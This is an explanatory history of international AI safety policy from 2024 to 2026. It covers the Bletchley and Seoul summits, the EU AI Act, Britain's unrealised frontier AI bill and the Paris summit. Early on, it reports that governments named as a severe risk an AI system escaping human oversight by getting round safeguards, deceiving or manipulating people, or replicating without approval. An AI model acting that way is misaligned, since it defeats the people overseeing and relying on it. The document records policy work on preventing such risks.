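# How political change outside the United States reshaped international AI safety goals, 2024 to 2026

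## What governments had agreed on AI safety by mid-2024

International AI safety policy consists of the agreements, public institutions and laws through which governments try to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Before 2023, legislators interested in AI mostly worried about biased decisions, privacy and the market power of large technology companies, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. Governments moved quickly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By August 2024, Britain had convened a first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, South Korea had hosted a second with Britain as co-chair, several countries had founded or announced public bodies to test AI models, and the European Union had brought a general AI law into force.

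Some of the politicians behind these agreements soon left office. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who called the Bletchley summit, lost a general election in July 2024, less than two months after the Seoul meeting. In other countries, new leaders and new economic priorities also later changed what governments wanted from AI policy. How much they changed depends on what they had originally promised, and most of the promises were less firm than the announcements suggested.

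### Frontier AI and the risks governments named

The agreements concern "frontier AI". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, as well as narrower systems with capabilities that could cause harm. The companies that made safety commitments in Seoul six months later used the same definition but excluded the narrower systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

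Under this definition, a model at the frontier in 2023 no longer counts once better ones appear. The term therefore stays current, but a developer cannot always tell whether a given model qualifies. EU legislators, who were writing a law, instead chose a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training the model. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when legislators proposed it, according to Ritchie and colleagues. A fixed threshold also has a weakness, because developers may learn to reach the same capability with less computation.

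The Bletchley signatories identified two main risks from AI models. One was deliberate misuse, which worried them especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also in disinformation. The other was that people could lose control of a system that does not behave as they intended, which researchers call a failure of alignment. The signatories accepted that either could lead to serious, even catastrophic, harm. They attributed these risks partly to the models' capabilities, which nobody fully understands and which are therefore hard to predict.

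Ministers in Seoul were more specific. In their statement, reproduced in full in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they named two capabilities that could pose severe risks. The first is meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. The second is an ability or tendency to escape human oversight, including by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human approval. The ministers did not claim to have settled how likely these risks were, and they wanted more empirical data on highly "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

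### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The UK government's list of signatories includes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as well as rich democracies, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ritchie and colleagues write that hawks in the Conservative Party opposed inviting China, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and nobody could be sure that Beijing would accept. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the text, making it the first joint commitment on AI risk from all the leading AI nations.

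The signatories agreed on a two-part agenda for frontier AI. First, they would identify the risks they shared and build a common scientific understanding of them, updating it as capabilities grew. Second, each would develop its own policies in proportion to the risks, including more transparency from developers, suitable measures and tools for testing models, and more expertise within government. They also said that the companies building the most powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

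The Bletchley Declaration did not oblige any government to take specific action. The signatories "resolved" to cooperate, acted "as appropriate" and accepted that national approaches might differ. They created no organisation and set no deadline, though they hoped to meet again in 2024. They wrote that developers should ensure safety "through systems for safety testing", among other measures, but did not specify who would run the tests. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, overstates this passage when it describes the Declaration as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. Its view that Bletchley established AI safety as a top concern for AI policymakers is better supported.

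Two more practical agreements came on the summit's second day, with different membership. In the first, ten countries and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, supported a plan to test models before and after release. The UK government announced at the close of the summit that governments would have a role in the tests, particularly where national security, safety or harm to society was at stake. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

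The other was a "State of the Science" report on what frontier models can do and what risks they bring. All the countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed to support it. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which governments establish a scientific consensus on global warming. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced that every country would nominate experts and that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, would chair the work.

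### Three texts from Seoul

The second summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. It produced a declaration by national leaders, a statement by ministers and a set of commitments by companies.

The smallest group of governments backed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. The same governments had supported the testing plan at Bletchley. In Seoul they described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, a wider brief than the first summit's, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. The most practical part of the declaration is an annex, the Statement of Intent, on cooperation between public safety institutes. In it, the leaders listed steps they might take, such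 as exchanging information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together, and said they aspired to form an international network.

China was not a party to the declaration. Ritchie and colleagues write that it "refrained" from signing, but this probably overstates how much choice China had, since CSIS reports that the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting.

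Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the second text a day later. Compared with Bletchley, the signatories now included Mexico and New Zealand but not Brazil, Ireland or China. Chinese officials still attended in person and joined the discussion on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The ministers' main new undertaking concerned risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or danger at which a developer or a government has agreed to act. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risk would be severe if not mitigated, and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to that point. Besides capability, the criteria they mentioned were how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, its foreseeable uses and misuses, and the setting in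 which people deploy it. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025.

British officials accurately presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds, but the ministers had committed only to try to produce proposals for discussion. They did not promise to adopt a threshold, and they did not decide what a government would do when a model crossed one. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe.

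Sixteen organisations signed the Seoul agreement for companies, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them all. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese firm, Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai signed although China's government had joined none of the Seoul agreements.

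Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the French summit. As the text in AGORA sets it out, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

- The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them adequately. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them.
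- It describes its countermeasures, such as changing how the system behaves or protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy in order to run the model.
- If a model reaches a threshold, the company goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. In the extreme case, where no countermeasure is good enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

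This goes further than anything the governments promised in Seoul, because it ties a threshold to a decision. But the companies themselves choose the thresholds, taking advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed one. They may revise their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold commercially sensitive details. Some supporters already saw the commitments as a step towards law. Bengio welcomed the pledge to halt dangerous models and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments helped lay a foundation for domestic regulation.

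### Why governments founded safety institutes

Governments founded safety institutes because they had little means of checking what companies told them about their models. Ritchie and colleagues describe a speech shortly before Bletchley in which Sunak argued that the state should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", since only the people who built frontier models were testing them, and even they did not fully understand the technology. He also asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. On that reasoning, a testing body could help governments prepare legislation, but it also gave ministers a reason to delay it.

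Britain built its institute out of a £100 million taskforce that Sunak's government had announced earlier in 2023, at first largely to strengthen the country's own AI capabilities. The government then refocused it on safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build human-level AI. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), with a mandate to "minimise surprise" from unexpected advances. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. By the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had said they would set up institutes too, CSIS reports, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office, part of the European Commission, would do the same job.

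The British institute's weak point was that it could test a model before release only if the developer gave it access, which no law required. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow such tests, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had still not provided access. The institute seems to have had the skill to run the tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it moved as fast as a start-up and began large-scale tests as soon as his company let it in.

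### How the AI Act is built

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is law, and companies that break it face fines. According to its opening recital, the Act is meant to make the EU's internal market work better through a single set of rules and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. The design still reflects that, because most of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

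The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gives examples of how the Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as "social scoring" of people by governments or companies. High-risk systems include those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Their providers must reduce risks, use high-quality data, give users clear information and allow for human oversight. Chatbot providers need only tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters and most other systems carry no obligations.

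Frontier models fit this scheme badly because a general-purpose model has no single use, so legislators added separate rules for such models during the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament added a requirement that developers be transparent with businesses that build on their models. Legislators later added a category for models with "systemic risk", those above the 10²⁵ threshold. The AI Office supervises these rules, and a code of practice was to set out the details. The rules on general-purpose models are the part of the Act most directly relevant to the concerns raised at Bletchley and Seoul, while the high-risk rules mostly protect people from harm in areas such as hiring, credit and medicine.

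Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned uses of AI and 3% for most other breaches, according to EUbusiness' *European Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, formally approved the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The Act entered into force on 1 August, but its provisions apply in stages. Article 113 contained the original timetable. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces it, and *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from the German occupational safety standards body KAN, annotates it chapter by chapter. The EU changed some of these dates in 2026.

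| Original date | What was to apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance bodies, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems that form part of products under other EU safety law |

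Under the timetable, providers of general-purpose models had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. Legislators also encouraged providers of high-risk systems to comply voluntarily before their own duties took effect.

### Six goals and how firm each one was

1. Binding rules for frontier developers in Britain. This was a promised law. Sunak's government accepted in February 2024 that every country would eventually want mandatory requirements for the most capable systems, but saw no need to act yet. Labour's manifesto then pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech of July 2024, the statement of the laws a British government plans to pass, though Ritchie and colleagues note that it did not fully commit to a bill in that session of Parliament. The promise was Britain's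 alone.

2. Shared risk thresholds. On the government side this was a declared ambition, which 27 countries and the EU supported in Seoul. China took part in the talks and did not sign. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, had separately made a voluntary pledge to set thresholds of their own.

3. Government testing before release. Here there were working institutions with money and staff, but they depended on voluntary access to the models. Ten countries and the EU had backed the testing plan at Bletchley with a group of leading developers, and the same governments backed cooperation between institutes at Seoul. China belonged to neither arrangement.

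4. A common scientific assessment. The countries at Bletchley, China among them, had agreed to support it in a chair's statement, a form with no legal force. It was nonetheless the promise that had produced a result soonest: Bengio's team published an interim report in time for Seoul, and the ministers there expected the final version before the French summit.

5. A regular leaders' forum on frontier risk. This rested on declarations and on each host's willingness to organise the next meeting. China had signed the Bletchley text, which looks forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", yet the hosts did not invite it to the leaders' session at Seoul. The forum's subject was already loosening as well. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their summit.

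6. The AI Act applied on schedule. This was law in force, binding in all 27 EU member states and on companies that do business there, wherever they come from. Non-EU governments, China's included, had no part in it. The dates stood in the regulation itself, so the EU could move them only by passing another law.

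## Britain's promised law on frontier AI, 2024 to May 2026

Britain's Labour Party promised a law on frontier AI before the election of July 2024, which it won with a large majority in the House of Commons. It could have introduced a bill at any point after that, and Britain did not need any other country's agreement to pass one. When a new session of Parliament opened in May 2026, the government had still not published a draft.

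### Sunak's reasons for holding back

Rishi Sunak opposed early legislation but never ruled it out. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He had doubts about writing laws for something nobody fully understood. His government told a committee of MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that it was "not afraid of legislation", but it also gave a practical reason to wait. Passing a law in Britain takes about a year on average, while developers were going to release their next models within six months. Voluntary testing could begin sooner.

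By February 2024, ministers did not expect voluntary measures to be enough against the risks from highly capable general-purpose AI systems, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary of the government's response to its consultation on AI regulation. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, reported in *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* that there were persistent rumours the Conservatives were already working on a law to make developers' voluntary commitments mandatory. If the rumours were right, the two main parties disagreed mostly about timing.

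### From the manifesto to the King's Speech

Labour sounded more impatient in opposition. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Peter Kyle, then its shadow technology minister, called Sunak an "inaction man" after Bletchley for declining to act on risks that Sunak himself had described as grave. Kyle wanted developers to report plans to train models beyond a certain capability, to test those models under independent oversight and to secure them properly. During the 2024 campaign he said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, according to TIME.

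In its manifesto, Labour condensed this into half a sentence pledging binding regulation for a few leading developers. The other half promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Computer Weekly reported that Labour also proposed a Regulatory Innovation Office in the manifesto, which would help regulators approve new technologies faster.

The pledge became weaker in the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), delivered on 17 July. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The official text gives the title of each planned bill in brackets after the sentence announcing it, but gives none after the line on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 new bills in the programme and noted that the government had "stopped short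 of proposing any specific laws" on AI.

Ritchie and colleagues conjecture that ministers feared losing overseas investment, especially American, from companies that can easily move. Kyle gave this idea some support as technology secretary. He said he was dealing with companies that outspent the entire British state on innovation, and he recommended "humility" and "statecraft" in handling them.

### What the short bill would have required

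Kyle told technology firms that he did not want a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which legislators attach many extra measures. The trade magazine Computing reported that he intended the bill to cover only the most advanced models and to do just two things.

The first was to make the existing voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. Kyle said so at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, where he also described the voluntary agreement as "working". Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduces his remarks. The law would have required developers to give the institute their models for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.

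The other aim was to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would have meant that an Act of Parliament set out its existence and functions. The institute belonged to Kyle's department, so ministers could reorganise it or change its job without asking Parliament. Kyle planned to make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". A minister confirmed both aims in the House of Lords on 21 November, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The minister added that the government did not want new rules for people using AI in particular sectors and would leave those to existing regulators.

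The obligations would have been modest. Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*, reported that Kyle told MPs developers would face no tougher conditions on safety testing than they had already accepted. He also wanted the law drafted broadly to avoid "over-regulation". However, companies would no longer have been able to choose whether to comply.

### One release under both systems

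Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much that could matter. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and Fortune (2025) reports that it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute for evaluation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available on 25 March 2025, and months later it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after that date.

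Google broke no British law by doing this. A duty to provide models before release would have required it to deliver Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier, and the institute could have reported a dangerous capability before anyone outside the company could use the model. This depends on how Kyle's officials would have written the duty. The plan that governments and companies supported at Bletchley covered tests both before and after release, so a bill that copied current practice might have allowed Google to do the same thing.

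A law would also have needed to define what counts as a release. Google opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, and days later, in early April, a Google product director said the company had not published a safety report because the model was "experimental". Under the voluntary system, Google could decide for itself what counted as a release. Under a statutory duty, it could still have argued that an experimental version did not count, but it would have had to persuade the institute or a court.

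At Seoul, Google and the other signatories had also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to explain whether outside bodies, including government institutes, had taken part in testing. According to TIME's chronology, Google published a first model card, the document in which developers usually describe their tests, 22 days after release, with only a brief section on safety. A 17-page update with specific evaluations followed on 28 April. In it, Google said the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level, and mentioned external testers without naming them. A bill that turned the Seoul promises into duties could have set a deadline for such a report. But Kyle's two aims centred on testing, and it is unclear how far he meant to cover publication.

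On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also reports the company's reply that it was honouring its public commitments and that the institute had been among the model's testers. No British authority had the power to decide who was right. The bill would presumably have given someone that power, but the government never published a text, so nobody outside government can say whether the institute could have delayed a launch or what penalty a company would have faced.

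### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

While Kyle was promising this law, the government was preparing a much larger programme to get economic benefits from AI. It asked Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley under Sunak, to identify opportunities in business and public services. The government launched his AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and accepted almost all of its 50 recommendations, which covered computing infrastructure, skills, the use of AI in public services and continued support for the institute's work.

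Labour had reasons to rely heavily on AI. It had promised the highest sustained growth in the G7, the group of large rich democracies, while ruling out higher taxes on working people and limiting its own borrowing. Ritchie and colleagues argue that these commitments left few conventional ways to pay for better public services, and they cite a Tony Blair Institute estimate that AI could save up to £40 billion a year. In its parliamentary written statement on the plan, the government cited International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year, but warned that the gains could come gradually.

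In the same statement, ministers repeated their intention to legislate on the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. But Keir Starmer, the prime minister, changed the order of priorities in his introduction to the plan, writing that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate", a position close to Sunak's. The plan also gave ministers more reason to avoid annoying AI companies, since they now wanted those companies to build data centres in a country that, Computing points out, already had some of the highest electricity prices in the world.

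### How the bill slipped

The first date to pass was the end of 2024, when a draft bill was supposed to be ready, as Chris Holmes recalls in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). Holmes is a Conservative peer with his own private member's bill on AI regulation (a bill introduced by a legislator who is not a minister). No draft appeared, and press reports based on unnamed sources conflict on whether one existed. A senior Labour source told the Guardian there were still "no hard proposals", according to Computing, while another source suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas but ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both accounts could be true if officials had drafted a bill that ministers had not agreed to.

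In February 2025 the expected date moved to the summer at the earliest. According to press reports rather than a public statement, ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared a backlash from it. That explanation is consistent with Britain's decision that month not to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which the United States also declined to sign. In public, though, Kyle still argued that growth depended on safety, telling Parliament on 24 February that the prosperity he hoped for was impossible unless Britain could mitigate AI's risks. His statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), also announced the institute's new name.

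By June 2025, according to press reports, Kyle was now planning to introduce a more comprehensive bill in the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. This was close to the Christmas tree bill he had told companies he did not want. Copyright was already bitterly disputed. Ministers had consulted on letting AI companies train models on protected works, and newspapers and the creative industries were campaigning against it. The safety measures were fairly uncontroversial because they mostly wrote existing promises into law, but adding copyright tied them to a dispute in which any decision would anger a powerful industry. It also ended any realistic chance of keeping Kyle's promise to legislate within a year.

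Reports of that promise gave different deadlines. Tech Monitor wrote that Kyle would present the bill in the parliamentary session then under way, which ended in spring 2026. The Financial Times reported that he would do so during the current parliament, which can last until 2029.

Starmer moved Kyle to another post in September 2025 and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. There is no public evidence that she dropped the bill, but she focused on other issues at first. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that in December she said she was "especially worried" about teenagers using chatbots and ordered a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act. Holmes says that the government had also signalled a consultation on AI legislation in late autumn, but that it had not appeared by March 2026. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*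 (2025), an article from inside the party, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. That may well be accurate, but it comes from a campaigner for stricter rules, not from the government.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), delivered on 13 May, does not mention AI, whereas the 2024 speech had included a tentative line on it. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, found the omission conspicuous because Labour had repeatedly committed to some form of AI legislation. Parliament had legislated on narrower questions in the meantime, and Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists AI provisions in that year's Crime and Policing Act, but these laws did not create the promised regime for frontier developers.

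The briefing notes that accompanied the speech did mention AI, under a Regulating for Growth Bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the bill would create powers to set up "sandboxes", in which businesses try out new products in real conditions under a regulator's control. Companies could test AI tools there with fewer safeguards, according to *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026). Two years after the government had planned to put requirements on AI developers, the main AI measure in its programme would relax requirements for companies bringing products to market. In principle, a government could do both by regulating a few frontier developers strictly and loosening the rules for everyone else. Labour's manifesto had proposed roughly that combination, but the programme included only the looser rules.

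Starmer was also in serious political trouble. Labour had done badly in recent elections, many of its MPs were trying to remove him, and Buckingham Palace had privately asked whether the ceremony should go ahead, according to The Week's *What's in the King's Speech?* (2026). The speech is therefore a poor guide to what a successor would do. His political trouble explains less about why the AI bill was missing, because his government still announced 37 other bills, some of them contentious.

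### The argument over waiting

The change of party in 2024 moved official policy towards regulation, from the Sunak government's expectation of legislating one day to the Starmer government's promise to do so soon. But Labour was still in office under Starmer when it dropped the promise from its programme, so the election cannot explain why no law followed.

American pressure explains at most part of why the bill stalled. The day after Trump won the presidential election, Kyle announced his plan to legislate, and ministers repeated it in Parliament that month and again in January, so they evidently thought at first that a law was still possible. The wording of the first King's Speech was already vague in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Worry about investment fits this timing better, but the only direct evidence that it stopped the bill comes from one unnamed source.

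The government publicly defended waiting by saying that AI was already regulated. Existing regulators supervise its use in their own sectors, and in December 2025 Kendall's department insisted that this framework could keep pace with the technology. Officials could point to apparent successes, such as a joint trial of AI in the nuclear industry by the nuclear regulator and the Environment Agency, which the minister in the Lords had described.

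This is a reasonable defence of having no general AI law, but a weak one for dropping the frontier bill, because a nuclear or medical regulator has no particular authority over how a company trains and tests a general-purpose model. The Tony Blair Institute, writing while the government was still drafting the bill, found merit in the sector-based approach but thought that frontier systems might need more centralised regulation. It also warned that many regulators lacked money, powers and technical expertise. Holmes makes the same complaint about the equality regulator, whose budget has been frozen for more than a decade. He adds that the government had itself indicated that frontier AI needed new primary legislation, which is hard to reconcile with the department's position.

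Ministers could have made a better argument based on the size of the British market. If Britain alone imposed new requirements, a developer might keep its models out of the country, whereas it would think much harder about leaving the EU. Ritchie and colleagues take this risk seriously and propose requiring only what leading companies have already promised to do, as Kyle also planned. A company would have little reason to leave Britain over tests it already accepts. It might still worry that a later government would tighten the rules once a statute existed, or the Trump administration might object to any foreign regulation of American models. Narrowing the first bill further would not have addressed either concern, because neither depends on what the bill contained.

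Critics also rejected the idea that Britain had to choose between rules and growth. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued in New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) that ministers had borrowed this idea from Silicon Valley, and that the Conservatives' reliance on existing regulators was only ever a stopgap. Holmes pointed to Britain's sandbox for financial technology, which he says nearly a hundred jurisdictions have copied, as a case where regulation helped an industry grow. After the 2026 speech, the think tank Policy Connect replied that sandboxes were useful but "not a substitute" for legislation. The financial example supports well-designed rules in general, but it is weaker evidence for frontier AI, where the companies are few, mostly American and less dependent on British customers.

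Much of the pressure on ministers to regulate AI was for laws considerably more ambitious than the short bill on testing that Kyle had planned. Neff wanted a law that settled who is liable when AI fails, and Holmes wanted one covering every sector. The LabourList article called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans, and suggested the institute as a possible regulator. More than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign for stricter rules in December 2025. Jonathan Berry, a former Conservative AI minister, wanted binding global rules and "tripwires" for very powerful models.

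## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

The summit series that Sunak started depends on whichever country hosts the next meeting. France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and gave it a new name, a broader agenda and a far longer guest list. At the Seoul summit, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris meeting, and governments had hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds by then.

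### The host's control over a summit

The series has no charter, fixed membership or secretariat to prepare its meetings, so the host picks the name, sets up the working groups, decides whom to invite and leads the drafting of the text that governments will sign. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. Co-author Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI and a lead British negotiator for Seoul, and organisers of earlier summits attended a workshop for the memo.

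The host's freedom to shape the agenda helped the summit series at first. A head of government who can build a summit around national ambitions has a reason to put time and prestige into it, and negotiators can use that attention to get commitments from other governments and from companies. However, the next host has no obligation to continue the work. Other governments can object, stay away or refuse to sign, but restoring a topic is much harder after the host has spent months preparing without it.

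The EU's member states had little left to negotiate by the time leaders reached Paris. They had already endorsed the summit's statement in a written vote that closed on the evening of 6 February, with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

### From "safety" to "action"

Whitfield pointed out in *The AI Safety Summit process* (2024) that the organisers at Seoul had already dropped "safety" from the summit's title. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and divided the preparations into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and the global governance of AI. It invited about 90 countries, compared with about 30 governments at Seoul.

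The summit placed safety in its "trust" track. Three weeks beforehand, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, an article from Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, still described safety as a core component of that track. Whitfield was less confident, because the track's main objective was to consolidate "the mechanisms for building trust in AI". His worry was reasonable, because people can trust a dangerous system, so a programme to increase trust could succeed without anyone testing models for dangerous capabilities.

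The working groups covered many subjects. The innovation and culture group alone involved 150 organisations from 20 countries and dealt with topics from copyright to reliable news, according to a handbook from the French United Nations association, AFNU (2025). The governance group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society bodies for seven months. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that they had tried to find points of consensus and map the whole field, which is a different task from negotiating a threshold. Safety frameworks were one item among many in that field.

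France had chosen its broader agenda before Donald Trump won the American election in November 2024. IFOW's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* reports that Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, outlined the five tracks after the Seoul summit. French officials had also told CSIS that safety would be only one topic among several.

### Macron's economic aims

Whitfield traced the French approach to a report by the country's Artificial Intelligence Commission, which estimated that AI could add €250–420 billion to French GDP over a decade. The commission criticised excessive regulation, supported open-source models and wanted to "de-demonise" AI. It also warned that France and Europe could face economic decline without much more investment.

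Emmanuel Macron, the French president, used the summit to seek that investment. His speech at the end of the first day was largely a pitch to investors (Macron 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He announced €109 billion of private investment in France from French and foreign companies, much of it for data centres. He offered investors 35 sites and low-carbon, mostly nuclear electricity, of which France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. He also promised to approve projects as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral after the fire, and to simplify both French and European rules.

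Macron defended copyright and the protection of children in that speech, but he did not mention the misuse of powerful models or the loss of control over them. He left regulation for the leaders' session the next day. There he again called for less red tape but also said AI needed regulation if people were to trust it, the German broadcaster DW reports.

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure, and companies said they would invest another €150 billion over five years, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). These sums were pledges that the governments at the summit did not negotiate with one another, but they were probably the summit's most valuable political result for France. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who criticised the summit's treatment of safety,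 called the summit "a successful fundraiser" in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI.

### What the signatories agreed

The leaders' text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its title resembles the position of the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, which wants AI to be inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy. The official list has 60 signatories in both the English text from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada and the French text in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025): 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. Some later counts are higher, probably because the French presidency let countries sign after the event. For example, Climate Action's *Leaders from government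 business and international organisations* gives 61 countries.

The signatories adopted six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and better international coordination. The priorities were not legally binding.

The signatories' most concrete project was a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared data, open models, computing power, auditing tools and training. Its founding members were France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The statement did not include a budget. The signatories also welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use and proposed a network of similar bodies to study AI's effects on jobs. Separately, France and two UN agencies launched a Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable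 AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

On safety, the governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing only one specific risk, the risk to reliable information. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or systems that escape human control.

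### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. It had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Five months later, a minister gave the same reasons in almost the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross 2025, *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*).

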